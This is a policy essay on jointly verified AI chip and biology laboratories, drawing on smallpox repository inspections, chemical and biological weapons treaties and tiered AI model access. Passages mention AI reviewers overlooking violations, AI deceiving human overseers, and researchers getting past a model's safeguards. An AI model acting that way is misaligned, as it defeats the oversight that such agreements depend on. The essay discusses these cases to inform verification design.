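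Money seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that the initial equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. The published summary does not explain how he reached these figures. According to a guess in Astral Codex Ten, all of Plan A's chip rules together would raise chip prices by a few percent. Even if both estimates were several times too low, the added cost would be small compared with the cost of the chips.

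Time is a more serious constraint. Harack and colleagues think rules about data-centre work cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. An effort that began now would finish in 2031, but in Plan A's scenario the American president decides in 2028 or 2029 whether to seek a deal. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined still needed years of research, and called a mutually trusted computing site "a tall order". Astral Codex Ten accepts that some of the equipment may not be ready and suggests cruder ways to shut down the chips until it is.

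Governments could also use inspectors in place of unfinished technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, examine the equipment by hand and question employees about their work. Scher and Thiergart agree that more physical access can often substitute for better devices. However, the inspectors would learn far more than a yes-or-no answer. A government might accept this for a few months in an emergency but not permanently.

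*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that methods for checking where exported chips are could later support an international agreement. One such method measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted computers at known locations. Using it to enforce export controls would give engineers experience with hostile users, but it would not test whether two governments could run a site together.

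### A chip-design laboratory

Much of this system could also work in a laboratory for AI hardware research, because engineers design chips on computers. The laboratory could record a hash of every run of its design software. The shared data centre could then repeat a sample of the simulations and report only whether each circuit stayed within agreed limits on speed and efficiency, so the rival state would not need to see the circuits.

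Several of the methods Scher lists for enforcing a research ban would suit such a laboratory. Engineers would register their plans before starting, keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and submit results for review before publication. They would work in secured rooms without personal phones or computers. Automated reviewers could check their files, and auditors could work at the site full-time, much as resident inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no forbidden work was under way. Scher thinks these statements would be cheap but of little use against a skilled adversary.

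Inspectors could count the masks, wafers and prototype chips, and match each one to a registered experiment. They could measure a random sample of the prototypes and store or destroy the rest. They could not check a physical experiment by repeating it, the way they can check a calculation, because a wafer takes months to pass through an advanced factory and small differences between machines can change the result. They would have to rely on machine logs, leftover samples and their own observations, all of which could expose the factory's trade secrets.

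For its research to be useful, the laboratory would also have to release more than yes-or-no answers, since whoever eventually manufactured the chips would need the complete design. The two-key lock that Harack and colleagues propose for AI models might help. The laboratory could encrypt each finished design so that a factory could open it only with the consent of both governments. If the agreement broke down, neither government could open the file and start production the next day. This would address part of Tom Davidson's worry about research that accumulates during a pause.

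But the engineers would still know how the design worked. No device can record what they remember, and the most valuable lesson may fit in one sentence, such as which of two ways of stacking memory overheats. Knowing which ideas failed would also save time for a secret project. Restrictions on later employment would slow the spread of this knowledge, but a government ready to break the agreement would probably ignore them. The lock would therefore delay a secret project for as long as the engineers needed to reconstruct the design, which might be months or years, depending on how much they remembered and how much AI could help.

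### A biology laboratory

A laboratory for high-risk biology research has fewer digital records to check, but it could log every order for synthetic DNA, every genetic sequencing result and every request to an AI system. It could also record who entered each room and when somebody opened a freezer. Inspectors could count the staff, the animals and the sealed containers of each microbe.

To check the contents, inspectors could choose containers at random and have a machine read the genetic sequence. The machine would compare it with the declared sequence and show only whether the two matched, like the information barriers used in warhead inspections. This would also help keep a dangerous sequence from spreading, which both governments might want, and the inspectors would be safer not knowing it.

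Counting works much less well for microbes than for plutonium. An inspector who knows how much plutonium entered a building can weigh what is left and notice a loss. A microbe multiplies, so someone could take an amount too small to be noticed missing and grow more elsewhere. They could also take the microbe's genetic sequence instead of the microbe itself. The sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 is about 30,000 letters long and would fit on roughly ten printed pages. A researcher could memorise a change of a few letters.

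Random checks of AI use are also weaker in a biology laboratory, because a single answer can matter. If one request in a million sought help with a dangerous virus, 3,200 random checks would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including it. By contrast, a chip company that trained a forbidden model would have to cheat on a large amount of computation, so random checks would probably detect it. A biology laboratory would therefore need a classifier to check every request and answer.

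Helpful and harmful work on a virus can use the same techniques, and machines cannot measure an experiment's purpose. Inspectors could compare the work with the registered plan and ask the researchers to explain any difference. Their judgement would depend on scientific knowledge and long familiarity with the laboratory, so it would be hard to reduce to a test that both governments approved in advance.

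Some past experience suggests that access would be difficult. The 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits stopped within a few years because of disputes over access, especially to military laboratories. A purpose-built joint site would avoid part of this problem because it would hold no secrets from earlier work, but verifying it would not reveal what the same governments were doing in their other laboratories.

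### Tampering, theft and more capable AI

A state that wanted to cheat would have a strong reason to tamper with the equipment and years to plan it. Harack and colleagues suggest using several independent systems, so the state would have to defeat the network recorder, the cameras and the power sensors at the same time. If three independent systems each had a one in five chance of missing an intrusion, all three would miss it less than 1 percent of the time (0.2³). A shared flaw would remove most of this benefit. To find such flaws early, the two states could publish the designs and pay rewards to anyone who broke them. They would also have to tolerate some false alarms, because a chip that stops responding is usually just broken.

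The secrets in a shared site would attract thieves, including other governments. Harack and colleagues believe that no civilian AI data centre could currently resist a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities, and expect that changing this would take years of sustained work. Cutting all outside connections would make the site safer but harder for the two governments to monitor from a distance. Keeping military work in separate buildings would limit what a thief or a dishonest inspector could learn.

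Trade secrets may be harder to protect than military ones. Inspectors in a data centre can mostly work with hashes without seeing the contents, but in a chip factory they would need to watch the machines. The owners might be Taiwanese, Dutch or Korean companies that did not negotiate the deal, and the company with the best process would have the most to lose from admitting its rivals' engineers. Koopmanschap and Barten recognise that such legal and commercial objections may stop an agreement before any technical limit does.

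More capable AI could weaken all of these safeguards. Davidson worries that a government could use AI to look for flaws in Plan A's monitoring equipment. The same concern applies here, especially if the AI found flaws faster than engineers repaired them. An AI with bad goals might also look for flaws for its own purposes. Someone could trick the automated reviewers, or the reviewers could deliberately overlook a violation. Scher and Thiergart think that, with a few years of work, developers could probably make today's AI refuse to help break an international agreement. They expect this to become much harder as AI improves, perhaps as hard as alignment.

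A glass splitter, a locked door and a count of prototype chips should be more reliable than a program that looks for suspicious code, because they depend less on clever software. Scher and Thiergart also favour very slow connections between groups of chips, which would let a model answer questions but make it hard for the groups to train a large model together. Even these measures rely on people to maintain the equipment and respond to its warnings, and a capable AI might deceive those people. The case for joint verification is therefore strongest while the AI inside the laboratory is no more capable than the experts guarding it, and the conditions for approving a laboratory would have to limit which AI systems it could use.

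## Smallpox: live virus research at two inspected laboratories

Governments already confine research on live variola, the virus that causes smallpox, to two inspected laboratories. Since the end of 1983, the only official stocks have been at one American laboratory and one Soviet (now Russian) one. The World Health Organization (WHO) approves every project that uses the live virus and sends experts to inspect both sites. The arrangement has survived more than forty years of changing relations between the two countries. But WHO's inspectors look for ways the virus could escape or be stolen, not for evidence of whether either country is making weapons.

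### From 75 laboratories to two

The smallpox eradication campaign aimed to end the disease and left the virus in many laboratory freezers. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in WHO's history of the campaign, describes how casually scientists once handled it. In 1954 two virologists put scabs from a patient in an envelope in a laboratory cupboard, then tested one a year to see whether the virus was still alive.

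In 1975 WHO began asking governments and 823 virus laboratories whether they still had variola, the virus that causes smallpox. At least 75 laboratories did, and a few others found some after declaring in good faith that they had none. WHO could only ask them to destroy the virus or hand it over. By July 1977, 57 had agreed. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia that October.

One of the laboratories that kept the virus was at the University of Birmingham in England. Janet Parker, a photographer who worked on the floor above it, caught smallpox in August 1978 and died. Her mother caught it too and survived. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, killed himself. British virologists had written a safety code after an accident in London in 1973, but it did not prevent the outbreak.

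The Birmingham outbreak changed the minds of several laboratory directors, and by the end of 1979 five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus had given it up. A WHO commission recommended allowing no more than four laboratories to keep it, with strict containment, annual reports and periodic inspections, and WHO's member states accepted this in 1980. South Africa, among the last to object, dropped its objection after scientists had copied all the virus's DNA in separate, harmless fragments, which they could study without the live virus.

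That left the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. Both had to build new high-security laboratories, which took more than three years, and they stopped work on the live virus in the meantime. Russia later moved its stock to Vector, a laboratory at Koltsovo in Siberia.

### How a project gets approved

Scientists need WHO's permission to use live variola and must work in the maximum-containment laboratory at Atlanta or Koltsovo. An advisory committee of scientists and regulators from every WHO region assesses their proposals and oversees the laboratory inspections. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that the committee assessed ten continuing projects in 2018 and the WHO secretariat approved them. WHO's *根除天花* (2024), the Chinese text of a report to its executive board, reports that the committee assessed 12 in October 2023.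 With so few projects, the committee can consider each one in detail.

The research has to serve public health, mainly through better tests, vaccines and drugs. Its results include tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, which American regulators approved in 2018, and another drug and a new vaccine, which Russia approved in 2022. Confinement has therefore not prevented useful work, although nobody can say how much more additional laboratories would have achieved.

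WHO also limits work with the virus's DNA. Only the two repositories may hold more than 20 percent of it, and nobody may genetically engineer variola or try to make live virus from DNA. In 2004 the committee backed adding a marker gene to the virus to help test drugs, as The Scientist's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reported, but it passed the disputed questions about genetic engineering to two other WHO bodies. The current rules forbid adding such a gene. These rules are formally recommendations, which WHO expects governments to write into their laws or safety guidelines.

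The two laboratories report to the committee on their collections and research, and the committee reports each year to the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states decide how long to keep the virus. In 1986 a WHO committee recommended destroying all of it the following year. The Assembly has since agreed several times that the stocks should eventually be destroyed, but has kept postponing the date so that research could continue. In 2018 most of the advisory committee thought that developing new vaccines no longer required live virus, beyond the studies already approved, but that developing new drugs still did. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus again in 2024 and plans to review the decision by 2029.

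There were good reasons for some of these extensions. Tecovirimat might fail against a resistant strain, for example, so doctors would want a second drug that works differently. But a laboratory opened for a limited programme can stay open for decades, so an agreement on chip or biology research would need to settle in advance who could close the site and on what grounds.

### What the inspectors check

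WHO is supposed to inspect each laboratory every two years. Its inspectors follow a European standard that covers 16 topics, including staff training, protective clothing, waste treatment, emergency plans and security. In May 2017, a WHO team spent five days in Atlanta, including one day inspecting the containment laboratory, its machinery, the virus store and an isolation hospital (WHO, 2018).

WHO schedules these visits for just after a laboratory's annual shutdown and decontamination, because inspectors can then enter areas that are hard to reach while staff are handling live virus. The timing also means inspectors don't see anyone at work.

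| What the inspectors examined in 2017 | What this could tell them | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Logbooks and an electronic inventory | Whether the laboratory kept good records of its virus | Whether there was any virus missing from the records |
| The containment laboratory while it was closed | Whether the filters, suits and waste systems were adequate | How staff used them with live virus |
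| A video of one transfer of material, which the team chose | Whether staff had followed the written procedure | What happened on other occasions |
| The long-term store, which two inspectors entered | Whether the virus was stored securely | Whether each vial matched its label |

The inspectors found no problems that required immediate correction. Less urgent problems included training records without the trainer's signature and protective filters that were missing from the regular maintenance programme. CDC had 30 days to send WHO a plan for dealing with them. The inspectors also closed a finding about risk assessment that had been open since 2013. WHO relies on publishing its reports and returning to see what has changed. The 2017 report states that CDC remains responsible for safety.

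The arrangement comes closest to joint verification when WHO invites representatives of one laboratory to observe the other's inspection. WHO does this so that the laboratories can learn from each other and see that it treats both equally. Two representatives of the Russian repository watched the 2017 inspection, but they could not attend the team's private discussions or the presentation of its results to CDC.

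A government that suspected its rival of weapons work would want its inspectors to arrive at short notice, watch experiments, test vials chosen at random and enter other buildings. The 2017 report mentions none of these measures. It says that federal regulators verify the American inventory every year, but Russia would have little reason to take the American government's word for it.

### The Soviet weapons programme

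The Soviet Union appears to have run a smallpox weapons programme while it was one of the two approved holders of the virus. Ken Alibek was deputy head of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories that worked on biological weapons, before he moved to the United States in 1992. He later described large-scale production of smallpox for weapons and research on it at Vector in the 1980s. Some details of his account are disputed, but historians broadly accept that the programme existed.

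The official Soviet stock was then in Moscow. WHO could have inspected that institute every week without learning what was happening at Vector or at military sites. WHO's history of eradication, written in 1987, recognised that a country might secretly keep the virus for use in war, but WHO had no means of looking for a hidden stock.

The same uncertainty has complicated the debate about destroying the official stocks. Before the Assembly discussed the question in 2014, The Independent reported that tension over Ukraine was likely to make the United States and Russia each more suspicious that the other would secretly keep some of its stock. Witnesses can watch a laboratory destroy the vials it has declared, but they cannot confirm that there are no others.

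### Forgotten vials and late inspections

Some hidden stocks are accidental. *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* (Grens) describes how a researcher found old vials of smallpox in 2014 while clearing out a Food and Drug Administration storage unit on a government research campus near Washington. WHO counted 16 vials that were labelled as variola or might contain it. Six held live virus, although the United States had supposedly consolidated all its stock in Atlanta three decades earlier. CDC tested the material and destroyed it in front of WHO staff and a member of the advisory committee.

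The American government could have honestly but wrongly declared that it had no smallpox outside Atlanta. An agreement between rivals would therefore need a way to report newly found vials without an automatic accusation of cheating. Otherwise, whoever found the next vial might be tempted to destroy it quietly. A state caught with a secret stock could use the same procedure as an excuse, so inspectors would also have to examine how the material got there.

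In September 2019 a gas cylinder exploded on the fifth floor of a building at Vector and started a fire. One person was injured. According to Fierce Biotech's *Blast rocks Russian lab that stores smallpox virus*, the laboratory and the local mayor both said there was no dangerous biological material in the room, which was under repair. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that a Vector researcher had died in 2004 after pricking herself with a needle carrying Ebola. Nothing suggests that the 2019 explosion endangered the smallpox stock, but the laboratory and the mayor had an interest in calming the public.

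WHO is supposed to inspect each laboratory every two years. Its *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than four and a half years. Atlanta went three years without an inspection, from May 2019 to May 2022. The Covid-19 pandemic probably explains much of the delay.

Inspections have stayed close to schedule since then, despite the war in Ukraine. WHO went back to Vector in November 2025 and to Atlanta in May 2024 and April 2026. The April 2026 visit went ahead even though the United States had given notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO a year later. In Atlanta the inspectors again found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO, and asked for a plan to deal with smaller problems. Both governments seem to regard these visits as worth keeping even when they cooperate on little else.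 It helps that the inspectors ask for little that either government would want to hide.

WHO is also slow to publish its inspection reports. The report on the 2017 visit came out 11 months later, and the reference number on the report of the 2022 visit suggests that it took about two years to release (WHO 2024). Such delays may be acceptable when the problems are faulty filters and incomplete training records, but they would be far too long for an agreement on AI, where a party that cheats might need only weeks to gain a decisive lead.

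### Making a virus without a sample

The two-laboratory rule rests on the assumption that anyone who wants variola has to get it from an existing stock. In 2016 the advisory committee learned that scientists had made horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. A Canadian scientist led the work as part of a project to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) argues that the synthesis brought the return of smallpox as a threat one step closer.

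WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) had already concluded that variola itself could be recreated, so destroying the last stocks would no longer be irreversible. The scientists who briefed the group thought that recreating the virus would take a deliberate and sustained effort and was very unlikely to happen by accident. How much skill it takes will depend on future technology, including AI.

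The information that makes this possible is available outside the two laboratories, partly by design. Scientists have published the genetic sequences of many variola samples, and in 2023 the committee recommended that the repositories sequence the rest and publish the results. Published sequences help other scientists develop tests and vaccines without handling the virus. According to WHO, the committee noted during the Covid-19 pandemic that one country had rebuilt the virus that causes Covid-19 from its sequence before the first case was reported, apparently meaning the first case in that country. The committee saw this as an example of how synthetic biology can speed up the response to an outbreak.

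WHO has kept tight control of the virus while encouraging scientists to share its genetic information. This was reasonable when only a live sample could produce more virus. Now the controls also have to cover companies that make DNA to order, and WHO's advisers suggested guidance on how these companies should screen orders.

### Confining other research in the same way

Confinement has worked well against accidents, with no known case of smallpox since the Birmingham outbreak. If every laboratory had the same small chance of releasing the virus each year, reducing the number of laboratories from 75 to two would cut the total risk by about 97 percent (1 − 2/75), and better containment should have cut it further.

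It would be harder to repeat this with AI hardware research. Most laboratories gave up variola because they had no more use for it once the disease was gone, whereas a chip company would be giving up its main business. A committee that meets once or twice a year can assess a dozen smallpox projects, but it could not assess the work of an industry with nearly a million employees. High-risk biology research is closer to the smallpox case, as long as it is defined narrowly enough to cover only a few projects.

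Leaked knowledge should matter less for chips, because inspectors can still watch the few factories able to make them. Biology has no such bottleneck, so keeping the virus locked up after an experiment might not be enough. A jointly verified laboratory would have to decide, before starting an experiment, which results it could safely publish.

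## Chemical weapons: small inspected facilities with production caps

The smallpox rules restrict which laboratories may use the virus and for what purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, also limits quantity. It bans chemical weapons but lets governments make small amounts of nerve agents for research, at facilities open to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague.

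### Who may make nerve agents, and how much

The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Guidance from the UK government (2016) describes Schedule 1 as chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no peaceful use. Schedule 1 includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas and the plant poison ricin. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more commercial uses, including ingredients for Schedule 1 weapons.

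The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the rules for Schedule 1 chemicals. Governments may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, which includes testing gas masks. A country may hold at most one tonne in total at any time and acquire at most one tonne a year, whether by making the chemicals, importing them or taking them from old weapons. It may make large amounts only at a "single small-scale facility", but it may make smaller amounts elsewhere.

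| Where | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single small-scale facility | All four | The national limit of one tonne | Yes |
| One additional facility | Protection | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

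At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The facility must also work in batches, not continuously. If one batch in all these vessels yielded 50 kg of nerve agent, a batch every day would produce about 18 tonnes a year, far above the legal limit. But at that rate, the facility would need more than 2,000 years to match the 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that Russia declared when it joined the convention. Inspectors can easily check vessel sizes, so even if a government falsified its production records, the equipment would keep the violation fairly small.

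These limits prevent a facility from supplying an army, but the permitted amounts are still very dangerous. About 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so in theory a tonne contains 100 million lethal doses and 100 grams contains 10,000. The exemption for ordinary laboratories spares universities and drug companies a lot of paperwork and makes sense if the main worry is war, but it would be much too generous for a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

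### Declarations and routine visits

The government must send the OPCW the location of a new single small-scale facility, detailed diagrams and a list of its equipment at least 180 days before it opens. The government and the OPCW must also agree on inspection procedures before work starts. On an initial visit, inspectors compare the building with the description and check the vessels. The government must give 180 days' notice before changing anything it has described.

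Each year the government declares what the facility did in the previous year and what it plans for the next. Inspectors can check the figures with simple arithmetic. If a facility started the year with 2 kg of a chemical, made 6 kg, used 5 kg in experiments and shipped 1 kg elsewhere, it should have 2 kg left. If inspectors find only 1.5 kg, the staff have to explain the missing half kilogram. The amount used in experiments is the hardest to check, because inspectors can't weigh what has been used up.

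Routine inspections continue for as long as a facility operates, and inspectors can install measuring instruments there. The OPCW bases the number of visits on the risk each facility poses. At the single small-scale facility, inspectors mainly check quantities. At the smaller declared facilities, they also check that nobody is making an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical and that the amounts suit the stated purpose.

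The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Only 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities, while 59 were at Schedule 2 and 3 sites and 130 were at plants that make other chemicals. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned that poor security and rising travel costs could prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

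OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 countries that declared Schedule 1 work for 2026, including the United States and China, so both accept international inspection of facilities that make some of the deadliest known chemicals. If a similar number of countries declared such work in 2025, more than half of them had no Schedule 1 inspection that year. Of the 90 countries that reported relevant chemical activities for 2024, 21 did so after the deadline.

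The inspections also depend on members paying their share. In November 2026, the Russian state news agency TASS reported that members had failed to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the OPCW's budget, and that the director-general had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December (*OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*, 2026). An agreement on AI would need money in reserve to prevent such a pause.

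### Inspections on demand

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. A government that suspects another country of hiding something can request a challenge inspection anywhere in that country, and the host has no right to refuse. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or by limiting access to rooms that the inspectors choose at random. Negotiations over access can delay entry to the site by up to four and a half days.

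A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States or China could block an inspection. The chemical rule is much stronger on paper, but no government appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection.

Uzumcu (2024), a former OPCW director-general, recalls that reports of chemical attacks in Syria continued after the country joined the convention in 2013. He thought a challenge inspection was the normal response, but no member would request one and he could not order one himself. In 2014 he created a fact-finding mission instead. Governments may hold back because a request could reveal their intelligence, invite a request in return, and embarrass them if inspectors find nothing. A quota of short-notice visits that required no accusation would avoid some of these problems.

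### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the convention after an attack with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus and agreed to give up its chemical weapons, but its declaration was incomplete. Since 2014 the OPCW has identified 26 issues with the declaration, some involving large quantities of weapons or nerve agent, and by March 2026 it had resolved only seven. Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

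Inspectors could see that Syria's declaration had gaps, but they made little progress until the government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let them visit undeclared sites, interview weapons experts and copy tens of thousands of pages of records. In May 2026 they found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The former government, which controlled the sites, witnesses and records, had therefore hidden much of its programme from inspectors for over a decade.

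Even with the new Syrian government's cooperation, inspectors lost most of their evidence at one site during a five-month delay. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the government to keep them there but postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and the government opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the removal was concealment or carelessness.

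Very small amounts are even harder to find. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the British foreign ministry (FCDO) accuses Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in Britain in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies it. Russia was not among the 24 countries that declared Schedule 1 work for 2026, which proves little because a country with no such work, or only exempt laboratory work, has nothing to declare. An assassin needs so little nerve agent that checks on production totals would probably never reveal it.

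### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate, so no inspectors had the right to look for the Soviet programme that Ken Alibek later described. It also sets no numerical limits, so members may keep microbes and toxins of any type and in any quantity they can justify for peaceful purposes.

The United States, Britain and Russia tried to fill the gap themselves with a 1992 agreement. It let American and British teams visit any non-military biological site in Russia, take samples and interview staff. Russian teams would then make comparable visits in the West, and visits to military sites would follow. The civilian visits took place in 1993 and 1994. Western inspectors saw production equipment that seemed far larger than peaceful work required, but their hosts gave civilian explanations. Russian inspectors visited drug-company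 plants in the West and raised suspicions of their own.

The three governments never agreed on rules for the military sites. Russia kept its military laboratories closed and demanded equal access to Western ones, and the process lapsed. The governments had left the hardest question until after the easier visits, and those visits had given each side new grievances. Rivals planning joint AI or biology laboratories would do better to settle access to military sites before the first inspection.

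Meanwhile, an expert group called VEREX had begun to study whether inspectors could tell if a country's biological stocks were justified. From 1995, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations of suspected violations. According to the Acronym Institute, about fifty countries, nearly all those taking part, had backed finishing the talks. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said no changes could make it acceptable. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (2002) that few governments had expected the United States to abandon the whole negotiating format as well.

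Mahley (2001), the American negotiator, argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put military and business secrets at risk. Meeting both objections would have been hard, because inspectors who see more can verify more but also learn more secrets. Supporters wanted any government considering a secret programme to worry that a visit might expose it, which was a more modest aim than proving compliance. That seems worthwhile, though the visits to Russia had already shown how easily a host could explain suspicious equipment. The talks might have failed even without the American decision, because some other governments were withholding agreement until they got changes that would have weakened the convention.

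In 2022 the members set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda. The group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). It held two more sessions in 2026. By the end of August, delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

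An agreement in December would establish one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, and outline what later talks on verification might cover, but it would not create any inspectors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal the whole process could collapse.

### Chemicals stay the same amount, microbes multiply

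A quantity limit suits chemicals because they don't reproduce. A thief who stole a gram would need ingredients and equipment to make more, and the Chemical Weapons Convention also monitors many of these. With enough food and space, a single bacterium that divided every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day (2⁴⁸), weighing a few hundred grams. A biology laboratory could therefore obey a one-gram limit at every inspection and still grow a dangerous amount within days of the inspectors leaving.

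A contagious microbe also multiplies after its release. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection (3¹⁰), so it makes little difference whether an attacker starts with a gram or a kilogram. Quantity limits are more useful for microbes that rarely spread between people, such as the anthrax bacterium, because an attacker would need a large amount to harm many people.

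Quantity limits can also work for poisons that living things produce, because these poisons cannot copy themselves. Ricin, which comes from a plant, and saxitoxin, which comes from microscopic algae, both count towards the same one-tonne limit as sarin. The limit applies only to listed chemicals, whereas the ban on weapons covers any poison. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general applied that wider ban to epibatidine, a frog toxin that five European governments say killed Navalny. The OPCW noted that any toxic chemical used to harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it is natural or synthetic. A similar general rule could cover new kinds of AI chip.

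### Counting chips and copying designs

Finished AI chips are more like chemicals than microbes, because they do not multiply. But they last for years, so a laboratory that made 1,000 prototypes a year would have 5,000 after five years unless the rules limited how many it kept as well as how many it made, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. New AI chips could also be about ten times as fast by then, whereas a tonne of sarin will be no deadlier, so a limit would have to count H100-equivalents as well as chips.

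Chip designs are harder to control, because copying a file leaves nothing missing for inspectors to notice. The same is true of a virus's genetic sequence, but a small laboratory may be able to turn a sequence into a virus, whereas making an advanced chip takes a leading factory. The closest parallel is probably the recipe for a nerve agent. Many such recipes have been public for decades, and the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on monitoring ingredients, factories and finished chemicals instead of keeping recipes secret. The same approach could work for chips as long as only a few factories can make them.

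A limit on quantity would reduce the danger less in a chip laboratory than in a chemical one. A chemical laboratory is dangerous mainly because of what it might stockpile, so keeping the stock small removes much of the danger. A chip laboratory's most valuable product is knowledge, and ten working prototypes might be enough to prove that a design is twice as efficient as its rivals and ready for mass production if the agreement collapsed.

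## AI for biology research: public models and vetted access

The smallpox and chemical weapons rules control dangerous materials and the buildings that hold them. AI companies control access to capable models, whose advice a biologist might also need. Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered one model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards block most biology research. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. OpenAI also gives vetted biologists more access than it gives the public. These arrangements are the closest existing approach to keeping dangerous research away from public AI, but no rival state inspects them.

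### What the public version blocks

When someone asks Fable a question, a classifier checks whether it falls into a restricted field. If it does, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the first version would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said the safeguards were triggering in under 5 percent of sessions on average. This average is a poor guide to how often biologists are interrupted, because most customers never mention a virus. The safeguards could interrupt a virologist in nearly every session and still affect very few sessions overall.

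Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards twice. A change in August cut biology blocks by about 85 percent, though virology and toxicology stayed off limits (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If Fable 5.1 kept to the August level, Fable 5.2 makes about 9 percent of the original blocks (0.15 × 0.6). Yet it still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a model called Opus 5. Most of the early blocks were probably on ordinary questions about health or schoolwork, so removing them would have done little for researchers.

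Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes Fable 5.1, the public version, and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model, so anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos. Soon after the June launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards against hacking. ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which the company says blocks the researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time. If 1 percent of attempts got through, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic can ban an account that keeps trying if it detects the attempts.

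A developer could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). A model trained without that data would be safer if somebody stole its parameters. It would also be less useful to vetted scientists, so the developer might have to train a second model for them.

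### Who gets the fuller version

Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity specialists. It then developed an access programme for biology with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. By November, organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program, as described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

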